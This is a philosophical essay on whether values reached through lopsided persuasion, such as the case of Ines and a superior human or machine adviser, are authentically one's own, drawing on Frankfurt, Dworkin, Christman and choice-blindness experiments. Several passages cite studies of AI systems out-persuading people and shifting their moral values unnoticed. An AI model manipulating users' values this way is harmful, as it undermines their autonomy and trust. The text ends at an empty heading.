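# Whether values reached under lopsided persuasion are authentically one's own

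## The question and the cases

A person has personal autonomy, or self-government, when she lives by motives and values that are her own. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value someone's own. The modern debate began in the 1970s with the work of Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, and its standard examples of motives that are not one's own come from brainwashing, hypnosis and addiction. Philosophers usually treat argument, by contrast, as a legitimate way to change someone's mind. Its legitimacy is less clear when one party reasons and persuades far better than the other. A person can leave such an exchange with new values, approve of them, and still have reason to ask whether they are her own.

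### Ines and her adviser

Ines thinks that people in the far future count for less than people alive now. She would choose to save one life today over two lives in five hundred years without much thought. She then spends a month talking with a human or machine adviser who argues better than anyone else alive. By the end, she believes that people count equally no matter when they live. On reflection, she also endorses the change, in that she approves of having the new value and of letting it motivate her.

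At least five different histories could lie behind this.

- (A) The adviser used false claims. It told Ines, for instance, that every philosopher who had studied the matter had abandoned her old view, and it knew this to be untrue.
- (B) The adviser used only true claims, but selected them to move her. It described at length what future children might suffer, and left out the special duties that many people think they owe to those they live among.
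- (C) The adviser gave a sound argument (valid steps from true premises) that Ines could follow step by step.
- (D) The adviser gave a sound argument too long for her to check. Suppose it ran to forty thousand steps, of which she sampled a few dozen, found no mistake, and accepted the conclusion.
- (E) Nobody argued. Someone altered her brain overnight, and she woke with the new value in place.

The argument in version C could run something like this. Suppose the weight of a life falls by 1 percent for every year that separates it from the present. One life today then outweighs about 23,000 lives a thousand years from now, and by the same rule someone living a thousand years ago could have treated Ines as one 23,000th of a person. Ines cannot believe that a date reduces how much a person counts, any more than a distance in miles does, so she gives up the discount. A critic would reply that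 she could have kept a smaller discount. The case stipulates an argument of about this length without this gap.

The first two versions are close to what people ordinarily call manipulation. Choosing which facts to present can be enough to steer someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of nutrition labels, which may be entirely accurate and still nudge shoppers to choose by health when they would have chosen by taste. Philosophers debating free will also imagine minds being completely reprogrammed, which the same entry calls global manipulation. Version E is a reduced form of this, since Ines loses one value and keeps the rest.

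Version C has the strongest support. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to win an audience over for a given purpose, with Socratic philosophy, which it treats as the only general model so far for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates manipulation from rational persuasion, in which honest and rational arguments lead people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. Version D is hard to classify this way because nothing in it is dishonest or irrational, yet Ines has taken nearly all of it on trust.

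In all five versions, Ines holds the same value, with the same strength and the same approval. Her beliefs and understanding differ, though. In A she has a false belief about philosophers, in C she could repeat the argument to a friend, in D she could not, and in E she has no argument to repeat. A theory based only on whether she approves of her value must treat all five alike. A theory can separate them only by how she came to hold the value or by what she now understands.

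### Terms

For his thought experiments in *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) defines a *value* as a positive motivation towards something combined with a belief that the thing is good. He calls this definition thin and offers it only to make his meaning clear. If Ines merely came to agree that future people count equally, without being motivated by the thought, she would have changed an opinion but not gained a value in this sense. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how conversations with AI assistants can weaken people's hold on their own lives, uses a stricter definition. It reserves the word for deeper principles that carry over from one situation to another, as opposed to preferences that operate in a single instance. Ines's new value meets this definition too, since she would apply it to nuclear waste and public debt as readily as to the climate.

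*Autonomy* means governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into two groups. Competency conditions include rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense her own. Autonomy differs from freedom, which concerns whether anything stops a person from acting; nothing stops Ines in any version of her case. A person can also lack autonomy in just one part of life. A smoker who cannot quit may run the rest of his life well, and Ines may be a competent adult who holds one value that is not her own.

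An *authentic value* is a person's own in the sense that acting on it counts as governing oneself. Authentic values need not be original, since hardly anyone invents a value. They need not be long-held either. If they had to be, nobody could change her mind and remain herself, and the question about Ines would already be settled.

*Lopsided persuasion* is persuasion in which one side argues so much better that the other cannot match, check or predict its arguments. Milder imbalances already exist. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations durably shifted moral judgements.

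### Correct, wronged, hers

Someone uneasy about Ines may be wondering whether her new value is correct, whether the adviser wronged her, or whether the value is her own.

Correctness cannot vary across the five versions. If the argument in C is sound then its conclusion is true, and a true conclusion stays true when someone reaches it through lies or surgery. So in version E Ines has a correct value, and it is hard to believe that it is hers. Before the month began she had the reverse, a mistaken value that was her own by any ordinary standard. (A reader who thinks the present really does count for more can swap the two views, so that the adviser talks Ines out of equality.)

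Mele makes the same point through praise and blame with two well-known characters, Sally and Chuck. Sally is good, Chuck is vicious, and each built their own character. In one story, manipulators give Sally Chuck's values overnight and she does something terrible. In the other, they give Chuck good values and he does something admirable. According to a review of *Manipulated Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mele holds neither responsible for the deed, so Chuck earns no credit for acting on his new values even though they are excellent.

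Whether someone wronged Ines is a separate question from whether the value is her own. If a small stroke had caused the change in version E instead of the surgeon, the value would be no more hers, but nobody would be to blame. A person can also be manipulated when the decision is her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes Tonya, who has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative trick to keep her from returning. The trick helps her stick to her decision, but it would still have been better had he found an honest way. The long argument over well-meant nudges shows that doing someone good doesn't settle whether she was wronged, and an adviser who deceives Ines has still deceived her even if the value she reaches is correct.

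False belief complicates this, because a person can be misled about the facts while her values stay the same. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade her that the land is degraded scrub, so that she misreads the facts but judges them by her own values. Or it might leave her understanding of the facts intact but press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic need above the forest. Or she might keep both facts and values straight but submit a comment, drafted by the assistant, that misstates her position. In Version A, the adviser lies about a fact and a value changes as a result, so the case starts as the first kind of fault and ends as something like the second. It is not obvious that a value stops being one's own whenever a falsehood helped form it, since many people owe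 a lasting conviction to a story that turned out to be untrue.

People find it hard to separate whether a value is correct from whether it is a person's own. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) used a sample of 803 Americans to repeat two experiments by Newman, Bloom and Knobe. Participants read about someone who had changed and judged whether the change reflected that person's true self. They saw more of the true self in changes for the morally better than in changes for the worse. In the second experiment, liberals saw more of the true self in moves towards liberal views, and conservatives in moves towards conservative ones. This effect of participants' politics was much larger than in the original experiment, with a partial eta-squared (a measure of how much of the variation in ratings a factor explains) of 0.35 against 0.04.

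This is a reason to doubt any quick verdict on Ines. Readers who already think that future people count equally will tend to feel that her new view is truly her own, while those who disagree will tend to attribute it to the adviser's influence. A partial remedy is to reverse the same version, so that Ines starts out counting future people equally and ends up discounting them, and check whether the verdict stays the same.

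Still, when people judge whether a view is someone's own, they consider how the person reached it as well as whether they agree with it. Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, kept the final view the same and varied how it was reached. Participants read about Eleanor, who enjoys meat, hears from a reliable friend that eating it is wrong, and becomes a vegetarian. Half read that she thought the matter through herself, and half that she took her friend's word. Asked whether Eleanor was "being true to herself", the first group gave an average of 3.82 on a five-point scale and the second 2.50. A second experiment, which used a seven-point scale, added a question about how to cook meat. Taking a friend's word lowered Eleanor's rating by 1.50 points on the moral question but only 0.75 on the cooking question.

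Participants' own opinions of meat-eating correlated with their ratings, much as Lee and Feldman's results would suggest, but because participants were randomly assigned, those opinions cannot explain the gap between the groups. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one vignette, and Brick leaves open what participants meant by the phrase and whether the ideal behind it deserves any respect. Still, it shows that most people would want to know how Ines arrived at her value before saying whether it was hers, and it suggests that they would be less willing to call it hers in D, where she relies on the adviser's reliability, than in C.

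### Three kinds of account

Procedural accounts hold that a value is a person's own because of how she relates to it or came to hold it, whatever its content. In the best-known versions, Frankfurt's and Dworkin's, the relation that counts is endorsing the value on reflection, as Ines does in all five cases.

Historical accounts add a condition on how the person acquired the value, so two people with identical attitudes today can differ in whether those attitudes are their own. These accounts appeal partly because a hypnotist could implant a person's approval of a desire along with the desire itself, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

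Substantive accounts make autonomy depend partly on content, for instance on whether a person can grasp what there is good reason to value. On such an account, Ines might approve of her value and have acquired it by fair means, but still fall short of autonomy because she cannot see why future people matter.

Historical conditions are usually added to a procedural account, so the first two families overlap. Substantive accounts have a different problem, which is that they bring correctness back into the question of whether a value is one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy in moral philosophy reports the long-standing objection that such accounts risk granting autonomy only to people whose way of life the theorist finds acceptable.

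### Why ownership matters

Suppose that a week after the month ends, Ines signs half her savings over to a trust that will pay out in three hundred years. Her children object.

One question is whether Ines's signature counts as consent. Manipulation is widely thought to invalidate consent, and medical ethicists often list its absence among the conditions for a patient's informed consent. If the adviser manipulated Ines, the trust may hold money that she never validly gave, even though she read the whole document and meant what she signed.

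Responsibility is another. If the gift leaves Ines's children in difficulty, they will want to know whether to blame her. Mele would excuse a person who acts on values that someone radically reversed overnight without her consent. Others would excuse her only in part. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* gives the example of Billy, a devoted parent of three small children who wakes with implanted selfish values and considers leaving the children alone all day while he plays golf. It proposes that the implanting reduces Billy's blame without removing it, and that the inclination to excuse him fully needs to be explained away. On that view, a person can be responsible for acting on a value that isn't fully their own, so responsibility is an imperfect test of authenticity.

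Another issue is the authority of Ines's values over her own life. People ordinarily have to respect an adult's decisions about her own affairs, even foolish ones, because the decisions are hers. The children might argue that stopping the gift would defend their mother's real wishes against an intruder's. This argument is tempting, but it is also dangerous because anyone who dislikes what a relative has come to believe could make it.

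An account of ownership can't be too demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) grants that everyone who governs herself is subject to influences she did not authorise, so a theory has to identify the ones that make "a mockery" of a person's authority over her own actions. Basic autonomy, the status that protects people from interference, has to include most adults. A condition that disqualified every value a cleverer person had talked someone into would also disqualify much of what people learned from parents, teachers and books. An acceptable account therefore has to exclude the overnight surgery in version E without excluding an ordinary education. The month of talks lies somewhere between the two.

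## Whether endorsing a value makes it one's own

A teacher, a book or a surgeon can give a person a new value. One way to avoid sorting good influences from bad is to ignore where the value came from and ask whether she endorses it now. On this view, Ines's concern for future people is her own if she stands behind it, but not if she regards it as an intrusion. Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

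### Desires about desires

Frankfurt begins with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. A person usually has several at once, and they can conflict. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves her to act, or would move her if she acted, her *will*. People also have second-order desires, or desires about their desires, as when someone who hates exercise wishes she wanted to exercise.

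Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but does not want to take the drug. Someone with a *second-order volition* wants a particular desire to be the one that leads them to act. Frankfurt reserves the word "person" for creatures that form such volitions and calls the others, including animals and very young children, wantons. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires leads it to act.

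Three addicts with the same irresistible craving illustrate the theory. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on that desire, but he never does. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

The unwilling addict *identifies* with his desire to abstain by siding with it against his craving. In Frankfurt's words, this makes the desire "more truly his own". He also withdraws from the craving, so he can say that a force other than his own drives him to the drug, even though the craving is one of his desires. The willing addict identifies with the craving instead. Frankfurt denies that his will is free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move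 him, so a desire can belong to someone who could never have resisted it.

Frankfurt doesn't require the volition to express a moral judgement, and he allows that a person may form it capriciously or for no reason at all. Endorsement is a stricter standard because it requires reflection, but Ines meets both standards.

### Dworkin's addition

Gerald Dworkin worked out a similar theory in the same decade and added a condition. In his early formulation, an autonomous person identifies with her motives and also has *procedural independence*, which means that nobody has influenced the identification itself in a way that makes it alien to her. His examples of such influence include hypnotic suggestion and subliminal messages. Other influences, such as a good education, improve a person's ability to reflect.

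The condition does not restrict what she can value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy in moral philosophy, it does not require her to want things independently of other people. A monk who has vowed obedience can satisfy it if he reflected freely before taking the vow. Philosophers who demand *substantive independence* would disagree, because they also require that other people not constrain a person as she forms her desires and plans.

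Procedural independence gives the expected answer at the extremes of Ines's case. It excludes the surgery in version E and allows the short, sound argument in version C. But to apply it to the selective truths of B or the forty thousand steps of D, one must first know which influences subvert reflection and which improve it, and that is most of what was in dispute. Dworkin later dropped the requirement of identification. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values.

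### The regress

If Ines's approval makes the value hers, something must make the approval hers. A third-order attitude could do this, but it would need a fourth, and so on without end. If the series stops at the second order, it is hard to see why second-order attitudes should have an authority that first-order ones lack. Gary Watson pressed this objection in *Free Agency* (1975), arguing that second-order volitions are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without settling which are the person's own.

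According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several critics argue that manipulation or oppression may taint a person's judgements about herself as much as it taints her everyday desires. People's reflective judgements are also often rationalisations.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He granted that there is no theoretical limit to the orders of desire, but thought a person could end the series without doing so arbitrarily. Suppose a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want this, he can properly answer that the question does not arise, because his commitment is decisive and "resounds" through all the higher orders.

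In later essays, Frankfurt said more about what makes a commitment decisive. *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) compares it to checking a sum. Someone who has added a column of figures could go on checking forever, but she has good reason to stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. A person identifies with a desire *wholeheartedly* when she is not divided about whether she sides with it. *The Faintest Passion* (1992) adds the idea of *satisfaction*, a state in which a person has no inclination to change how things stand within her. Because satisfaction is an absence of restlessness rather than another attitude, it needs no further endorsement.

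This answers the regress well as a puzzle about levels, but it does much less to address the worry that the reflection itself is tainted. How firmly a person holds a commitment doesn't show what made it firm, and a skilled hypnotist could presumably supply the firmness too. Someone could also end a person's restlessness by removing whatever she was restless about.

### All five versions pass

If endorsement alone makes a value one's own, with no condition on procedure or history, Ines owns her value in all five versions. Even in version E, where a surgeon gave her the value, it counts as hers because after waking up with it she thought about it, found that it fitted everything she now believed, and wants to live by it.

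Requiring the endorsement to be wholehearted doesn't help and may make things worse. In version C, Ines gave up a view she had held for years, and she might well still feel some attachment to it. She may feel a twinge when she thinks of the one person she could have saved today. In version D, she has thousands of unchecked steps to worry about. But a competent surgeon would have removed such reservations along with the old view. If a value is her own only to the extent that she is undivided about it, brain surgery could make it more fully hers than an honest argument would.

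One might instead ask whether the Ines of version A would still approve if she learned about the lie. John Christman's historical test is based on this question, which is sensible but concerns how she came by the value.

### Why Frankfurt accepts this

Frankfurt did not regard such cases as a refutation. In a footnote to his 1971 paper, he had already considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted. He says that both men may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment.

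Frankfurt was blunter in a later reply to the philosopher John Martin Fischer, which Cyr (2018) quotes at length in *Carving a Life from Legacy*. He writes that if a manipulator gave a person an entirely new character, she would be morally responsible for what she did with it. Circumstances beyond anyone's control shape everyone, he argues, and can change a person radically without ending her responsibility. He thinks it makes no difference whether the cause is a natural force or another person's design.

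De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, class Frankfurt's reply as the "hardest" of those that hold manipulated agents responsible, since on his view manipulation does not even reduce responsibility. They also quote an earlier passage in which Frankfurt says that when people choose in order to gain a benefit or escape an injury, the origin of the conditions behind the choice does not affect how *autonomous* it is. So he seems to have held the same view of autonomy as of responsibility.

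Cyr defends the core of the argument. A person's first free action must come from a character she did not control, because controlling it would have required an earlier free action. So anyone who thinks people ever act freely must accept that a free action can come from an unchosen character. Cyr softens Frankfurt's conclusion by treating freedom as a matter of degree. A novice tennis player controls where her serve lands, but less well than an expert does. Similarly, a manipulated person controls what she does, but less fully than other people do.

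The argument works against anyone who requires Ines to have chosen her values from nothing, but it is weaker against the ordinary complaint about version E. A small child has no earlier values for her upbringing to override, whereas Ines had a settled view and the surgeon removed it without asking her. Frankfurt could reply that an illness or a bereavement can also overturn a person's values quickly, and that the person's friends would not usually say the new values belong to somebody else.

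That reply is more convincing about responsibility than about authenticity. De Marco and Cyr report Fischer's suggestion that people who excuse a manipulated agent are really noticing a loss of autonomy, which responsibility does not require. If Fischer is right, Ines could be fully responsible for the trust and still have acted on a value that was not her own.

### When the process wins its own approval

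A defender of endorsement might also require Ines to approve of how she changed, as well as of the result. A value implanted by surgery would then fail the test if the patient was horrified to learn of the operation. But suppose the surgeon in version E confesses the next morning and Ines thinks it over. She now believes that people count equally whenever they live, so she also believes that until yesterday she was making a serious moral mistake. She may resent not being asked, but on balance she is glad of the operation because it corrected that mistake.

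She reached that gladness by ordinary reasoning from the value itself, without anyone having to implant it. This is *self-ratification*: a process that changes someone's values tends to leave her approving of the process. She would likewise have thanked a surgeon who had made her care less about future people. She could also have thanked either of two advisers who argued for opposite conclusions, or one adviser who presented the same arguments in a different order, if the order affected which values she ended up with.

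The same problem arises for a theory about the nature of value. Some philosophers hold that a person should value whatever an idealized version of her would value, so they have to say which way of idealizing her is the right one. Her approval after going through a procedure can't show that it was the right one, because almost any procedure could win that approval. Even brainwashing that turned her into a fanatic could leave her grateful for what she took to be insight.

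Self-ratification is not a sign that anything has gone wrong. In version C, Ines also approves of her month of argument, and she has good reason to. But most processes that change values make disapproval less likely, so we learn little from her approval, though her disapproval would have been informative.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Surgery that changes a single value is imaginary, but psychologists have used simple tricks to get people to endorse views they had just rejected. In a *choice blindness* experiment, researchers secretly swap a person's choice for another and see whether she notices. Participants in the first one chose the more attractive of two faces and explained why, but in three of fifteen trials a card trick gave them the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that they missed 87 percent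 of the swaps at the time, and some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the group rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

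The researchers then asked participants to turn back to the first page, read out three of their answers and explain them. By this point a slip of paper with some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now saw her own mark of agreement next to a statement that it should be permitted.

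The trick reversed two of each participant's answers, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers had been reversed. By their unanimous judgment, 53 percent of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original position. These people had not simply been indifferent, since the average undetected reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating had been a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals.

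*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a second experiment, conducted near the end of the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Of the 162 volunteers, 113 received altered answers and 47 served as a control group; the researchers excluded the other two after the trick failed. Participants said how they meant to vote and rated twelve policies on which the two coalitions disagreed. The experimenter then covered each manipulated participant's answers with a forged set that favoured the other side.

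Participants corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92 percent accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp. When they marked their voting intention again on a 100-millimetre line, the manipulated group had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the forged score, compared with 1.7 in the control group. The researchers describe 48 percent as willing to consider changing coalition, a generous count because it includes the 12 percent who were undecided both before and after. About 10 percent switched from one side to the other.

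The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions run before the 2015 presidential run-off. In the streets of Buenos Aires, 56 people faced the same kind of trick and caught 40 percent of the altered answers, but nobody who had named a candidate changed their mind. Another 3,106 people completed an online version, in which 55 percent of the alterations went unnoticed. There, 5 percent of the manipulated group switched votes, compared with 3.9 percent of the control group, a difference that could easily have been chance.

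Online participants also reported less confidence in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they let the alteration stand. Rieznik and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants unconsciously detected the changes. The difference could also arise because the software always moved an altered answer to just past the midpoint of the scale, and people may feel less sure of a moderate answer than of a strong one.

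These findings do not show that a trick with a clipboard can give anyone a new value. Participants rated statements and explained their answers to a stranger, which is much less than forming a lasting motive joined to a belief that something is good, or reflecting for a month. The Swedish researchers also told participants about the trick at the end of the session, so nobody knows how long the reversed opinions would have lasted. Participants' commitments also helped some of them resist. In the moral survey, people noticed more reversals when they had agreed or disagreed strongly. In the election study, about half of those who were not swayed by the forged score cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

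The experiments do weaken endorsement as *evidence*. If Ines's children want to know whether she really stands behind her new value, they would naturally ask her to explain it and see whether she defends it sincerely and well. But about half the people in the park defended an opinion that way when it was contrary to one they had given minutes earlier, and the experimenters had offered them no arguments.

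*Depolarizing American voters* (2020), which reports similar experiments in the United States, suggests that people treat their own survey answers as behaviour to interpret, and infer their reasons from them. On this explanation, a person asked whether she endorses something partly constructs the endorsement as she answers. Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that opinions open to reversal were never real, since it would mean that half the Swedish population had no views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest instead that people can see something in both sides of a hard question, and that the altered form led them to argue for the side they had passed over. If so, the endorsement was sincere but depended heavily on what the person believed she already thought.

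### What a person's rejection shows

Endorsement is more useful for ruling values out than for ruling them in. A less thorough surgeon might have given Ines the motive to put future people first but left the rest of her outlook alone. She would wake with a strong urge to give her savings to people not yet born, find it absurd, and be unable to shake it off, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Her rejection of the urge would be reason enough to doubt that it was her own, even for someone who didn't know about the operation.

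The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "identifying" with a trait can mean either acknowledging it or approving of it. People can acknowledge almost anything as part of themselves, including an addiction, so acknowledging a trait does little to show that it is their own. But ownership can't require approval, because a fault that someone dislikes in themselves, such as a bad temper, can still be thoroughly their own.

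A person who rejects one of her own values is at odds with herself in a way that a man who regrets his temper is not, because to hold a value is partly to believe that something is good. But other people can also induce this rejection. A strict upbringing can leave someone ashamed of an ambition that shapes everything she does, and a persuasive enough adviser could presumably talk Ines out of something she had always cared about. Her rejection of a value is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that it is not hers. If she came to reject her concern for the distant future, her children would have a far better case for undoing the trust, because they would no longer be opposing her judgement.

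## How a value was acquired, and whether one would repudiate it

Two people with very different pasts can approve of the same value equally firmly. The philosopher John Christman concluded that a person's present state of mind cannot settle whether her values are her own. His *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) considers a rival to Frankfurt's theory. According to this rival, a person governs herself when her desires, standards and highest principles all fit together. Christman objects that a manipulator could produce a mind that fits together perfectly. Requiring the fit to last a lifetime would not help, he adds, because a person who has been brainwashed severely enough will keep developing in the direction her brainwashers chose.

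A person's values may not be her own even if nothing stops her from acting on them. Hypnosis, for example, changes what a person wants without stopping her from doing it. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman (1991) describes a woman raised to want only to serve her husband, who stays with him although she is free to leave. He concludes that the conditions for autonomy should concern how desires form rather than how they are arranged at any one time.

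### Not resisting the change

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when attending to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance did not arise (or would not have arisen) under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
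3. the self-reflection in condition 1 is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

A person attends to a desire's development if they have a reasonably full description of the reasoning or causes behind it, and resists that development if they try to counteract those factors. People rarely attend to how their desires develop, so most cases depend on whether the person would have resisted if they had.

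Christman uses the condition about inhibiting factors to avoid a regress in which each approval needs a higher one. He doesn't require a person to have a further attitude approving of her failure to resist. It is enough that factors such as drugs or emotional stress did not impair her reflection. He makes an exception if she chose the impairment with a clear head, as a smoker might by booking a hypnotist.

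Reflection is minimally rational if no manifest inconsistency in the person's beliefs or preferences contributes to the desire, even if her beliefs are false. Christman worries that if autonomy required good evidence, any line between enough evidence and too little would look arbitrary. If autonomy required correct values, a government could override people's mistaken ones and claim to be setting them free.

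Mele noticed that the rationality condition covers only the reflection through which a desire develops, so a person who formed a desire rationally might still hold on to it irrationally. Christman told him in correspondence that he wanted the condition to cover the present as well. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, also extended his account from desires to values and character traits, so it covers Ines's concern for future people. In a footnote he admitted that a difficulty remains, because he might love being able to play the piano but hate his teacher's methods.

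### Not being estranged from the result

A pianist who would have resisted her lessons fails the 1991 test, even if music is now the centre of her life. Christman later changed the test to avoid this result. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* (2005), he says that what matters is how a person regards the trait given its origins, not how she regards the origins. Someone may think her upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave her. He contrasts this with a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, an episode she had repressed. If she would then disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in doubt.

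Christman's *The Politics of Persons* (2009) contains the full revised account, which Quante (2012) reproduces in *Autonomous by default*. The account applies to a person's basic organising values and commitments, and it has two requirements. The person must be competent, meaning that she can form effective intentions based on the value and has a general capacity to reflect on it critically. The value must also be authentic, meaning that she would not be alienated from it if she reflected on it at length, without distortion, in a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of how it arose.

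To be *alienated* from a value, in this sense, is to feel and judge that it cannot belong in an acceptable story of one's life, given one's lasting sense of who one is. The *non-alienation* requirement is that one would not be alienated from the value when considering it under a variety of conditions, since a single verdict might reflect a mood. Schnieder (2012) explains in *Die Funktion der Non-Alienation-Bedingung in John Christmans Autonomiekonzeption* that Christman takes the same result in different circumstances as a sign of settled character.

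Christman chose non-alienation because he thought neither sense of "identifying" with a trait was a suitable requirement. Acknowledging the trait is too weak, and approving of it wholeheartedly is too strong, since everyone has some inner conflict and an "ironic acceptance" of it may even be healthy. Alienation is more drastic than a lack of enthusiasm, because the alienated person feels constricted by the trait, as if by an external force, and wants to reject it and resist its effects. The twinge Ines may still feel in version C would count against the value being her own if ownership required wholeheartedness, but it is much weaker than alienation.

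### What Ines would have to learn

The test depends on how much Ines knows when she looks back. According to a passage that Schnieder quotes from the 2009 book, her understanding of how she came by the value need only be "consistent with accepted evidence and known causal consequences". If the surgeon in version E left no scar and no records, a story in which Ines just woke up with a new outlook might meet that standard. The more carefully manipulators hid what they did, the harder it would be for the test to rule them out. The test is more useful if the imagined Ines knows what happened.

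In version A, she would learn that many philosophers still hold her old view and that the adviser knew this. If the supposed consensus was mostly what persuaded her, she might feel that the value was the adviser's project rather than hers and want to be rid of it. If the lie only got her to take the question seriously, and she then found reasons she still accepts, she might be furious with the adviser but keep the value. She could also drop it without feeling estranged from it, as people drop a plan when they find they had the wrong date. Because Christman doesn't require true beliefs, he could say that in this last case the value had been hers but rested on a mistake.

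In version B, she would learn that the adviser chose its facts for their effect. If she learns only that, she may not mind, since barristers and charities do the same. In a fairer test, she would also learn about the special duties that the adviser left out. But that would give her a new argument, and she might change her mind because the argument was good, which would reveal little about whether the value had been hers.

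Little in Version C would surprise her, because she followed every step. Even if she learned that the adviser had planned the whole month to bring her to this conclusion, she could go through the argument again on her own and find that it still worked.

In version D, Ines already knows that she checked only a few dozen of the forty thousand steps. For desires with purely physical causes, such as tiredness, Christman lets the description stop at whatever level the person can understand, as long as it doesn't contradict a true description at a deeper level. If he allowed the same for reasoning, "I trusted an adviser after sampling its work" would be a sufficient description. Ines might feel uneasy about living by a conclusion she can't explain, but that isn't the same as repudiating it, so the value would probably pass Christman's test.

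Version E shows a drawback of the revision. Under the 1991 wording, the test is whether Ines would have resisted the operation if she had attended to it, and before the surgery she surely would have. Under the 2009 wording, the test is how she regards the value afterwards, knowing about the surgery. She could hate the surgeon and still keep the value, just as the pianist still loves playing although she hates her teacher. The revision that lets the pianist's love of playing count as her own could therefore do the same for an implanted value.

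Christman could reply that an implanted value would not fit into the story of Ines's life. When she traces the value back, she finds no conversation, experience or period of doubt, only a night's sleep. Some people would find that gap intolerable and reject the value. Others would treat it as a strange piece of luck, and their value would pass Christman's test.

### The changed person as judge

In each version, the person who looks back is the one who came out of the month of talks (or the operation). Christman does not think she could judge from any other standpoint. Schnieder quotes another passage in which Christman says that the person who reflects is "in part defined by the very value commitments under review". Judging from that standpoint is reasonable in ordinary life, where people examine one commitment at a time and rely on the rest. But a persuasive adviser may have changed several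 of the commitments Ines would rely on.

Suppose that, during the month, the adviser also taught her to regard special concern for the living as a bias, like favouring people who share one's accent. She then learns that the adviser deliberately left out the case for special duties. This would have alarmed her before the month began, but now she thinks the adviser spared her a distraction. She sincerely doesn't feel estranged from her new view, and she would feel the same at work, on holiday or at a funeral, because the adviser changed her standards as well as her conclusion. Self-ratification therefore recurs even when she is told the whole history.

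In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman discusses Robert Young's proposal that a desire is a person's own if she still identifies with it after learning where it came from. He objects that strong enough conditioning could control whether she identifies with the desire, even after she learns its source. His own account deals with this by excluding factors that distort reflection. In 2005 he describes these as factors that "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result". His examples include drugs, torture, and schooling that gives a person little chance to raise questions or reach her own conclusions.

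But a guaranteed result doesn't always indicate distortion. Someone who understands a proof that there are infinitely many primes will accept it every time she thinks it through, and Ines may be in the same position with the argument in version C. To exclude conditioning but not proof, Christman would have to say which ways of guaranteeing a result are legitimate. Schnieder argues that Christman never supplies this standard. He notes that it is easy to condemn a malicious neurosurgeon, but much harder to say how growing up in a sect differs from growing up in an established religious community.

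In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy in moral philosophy, revised in 2025, Christman writes that it is not clear whether considering a person's history avoids the problems of theories based on inner reflection.

### Finding a more independent judge

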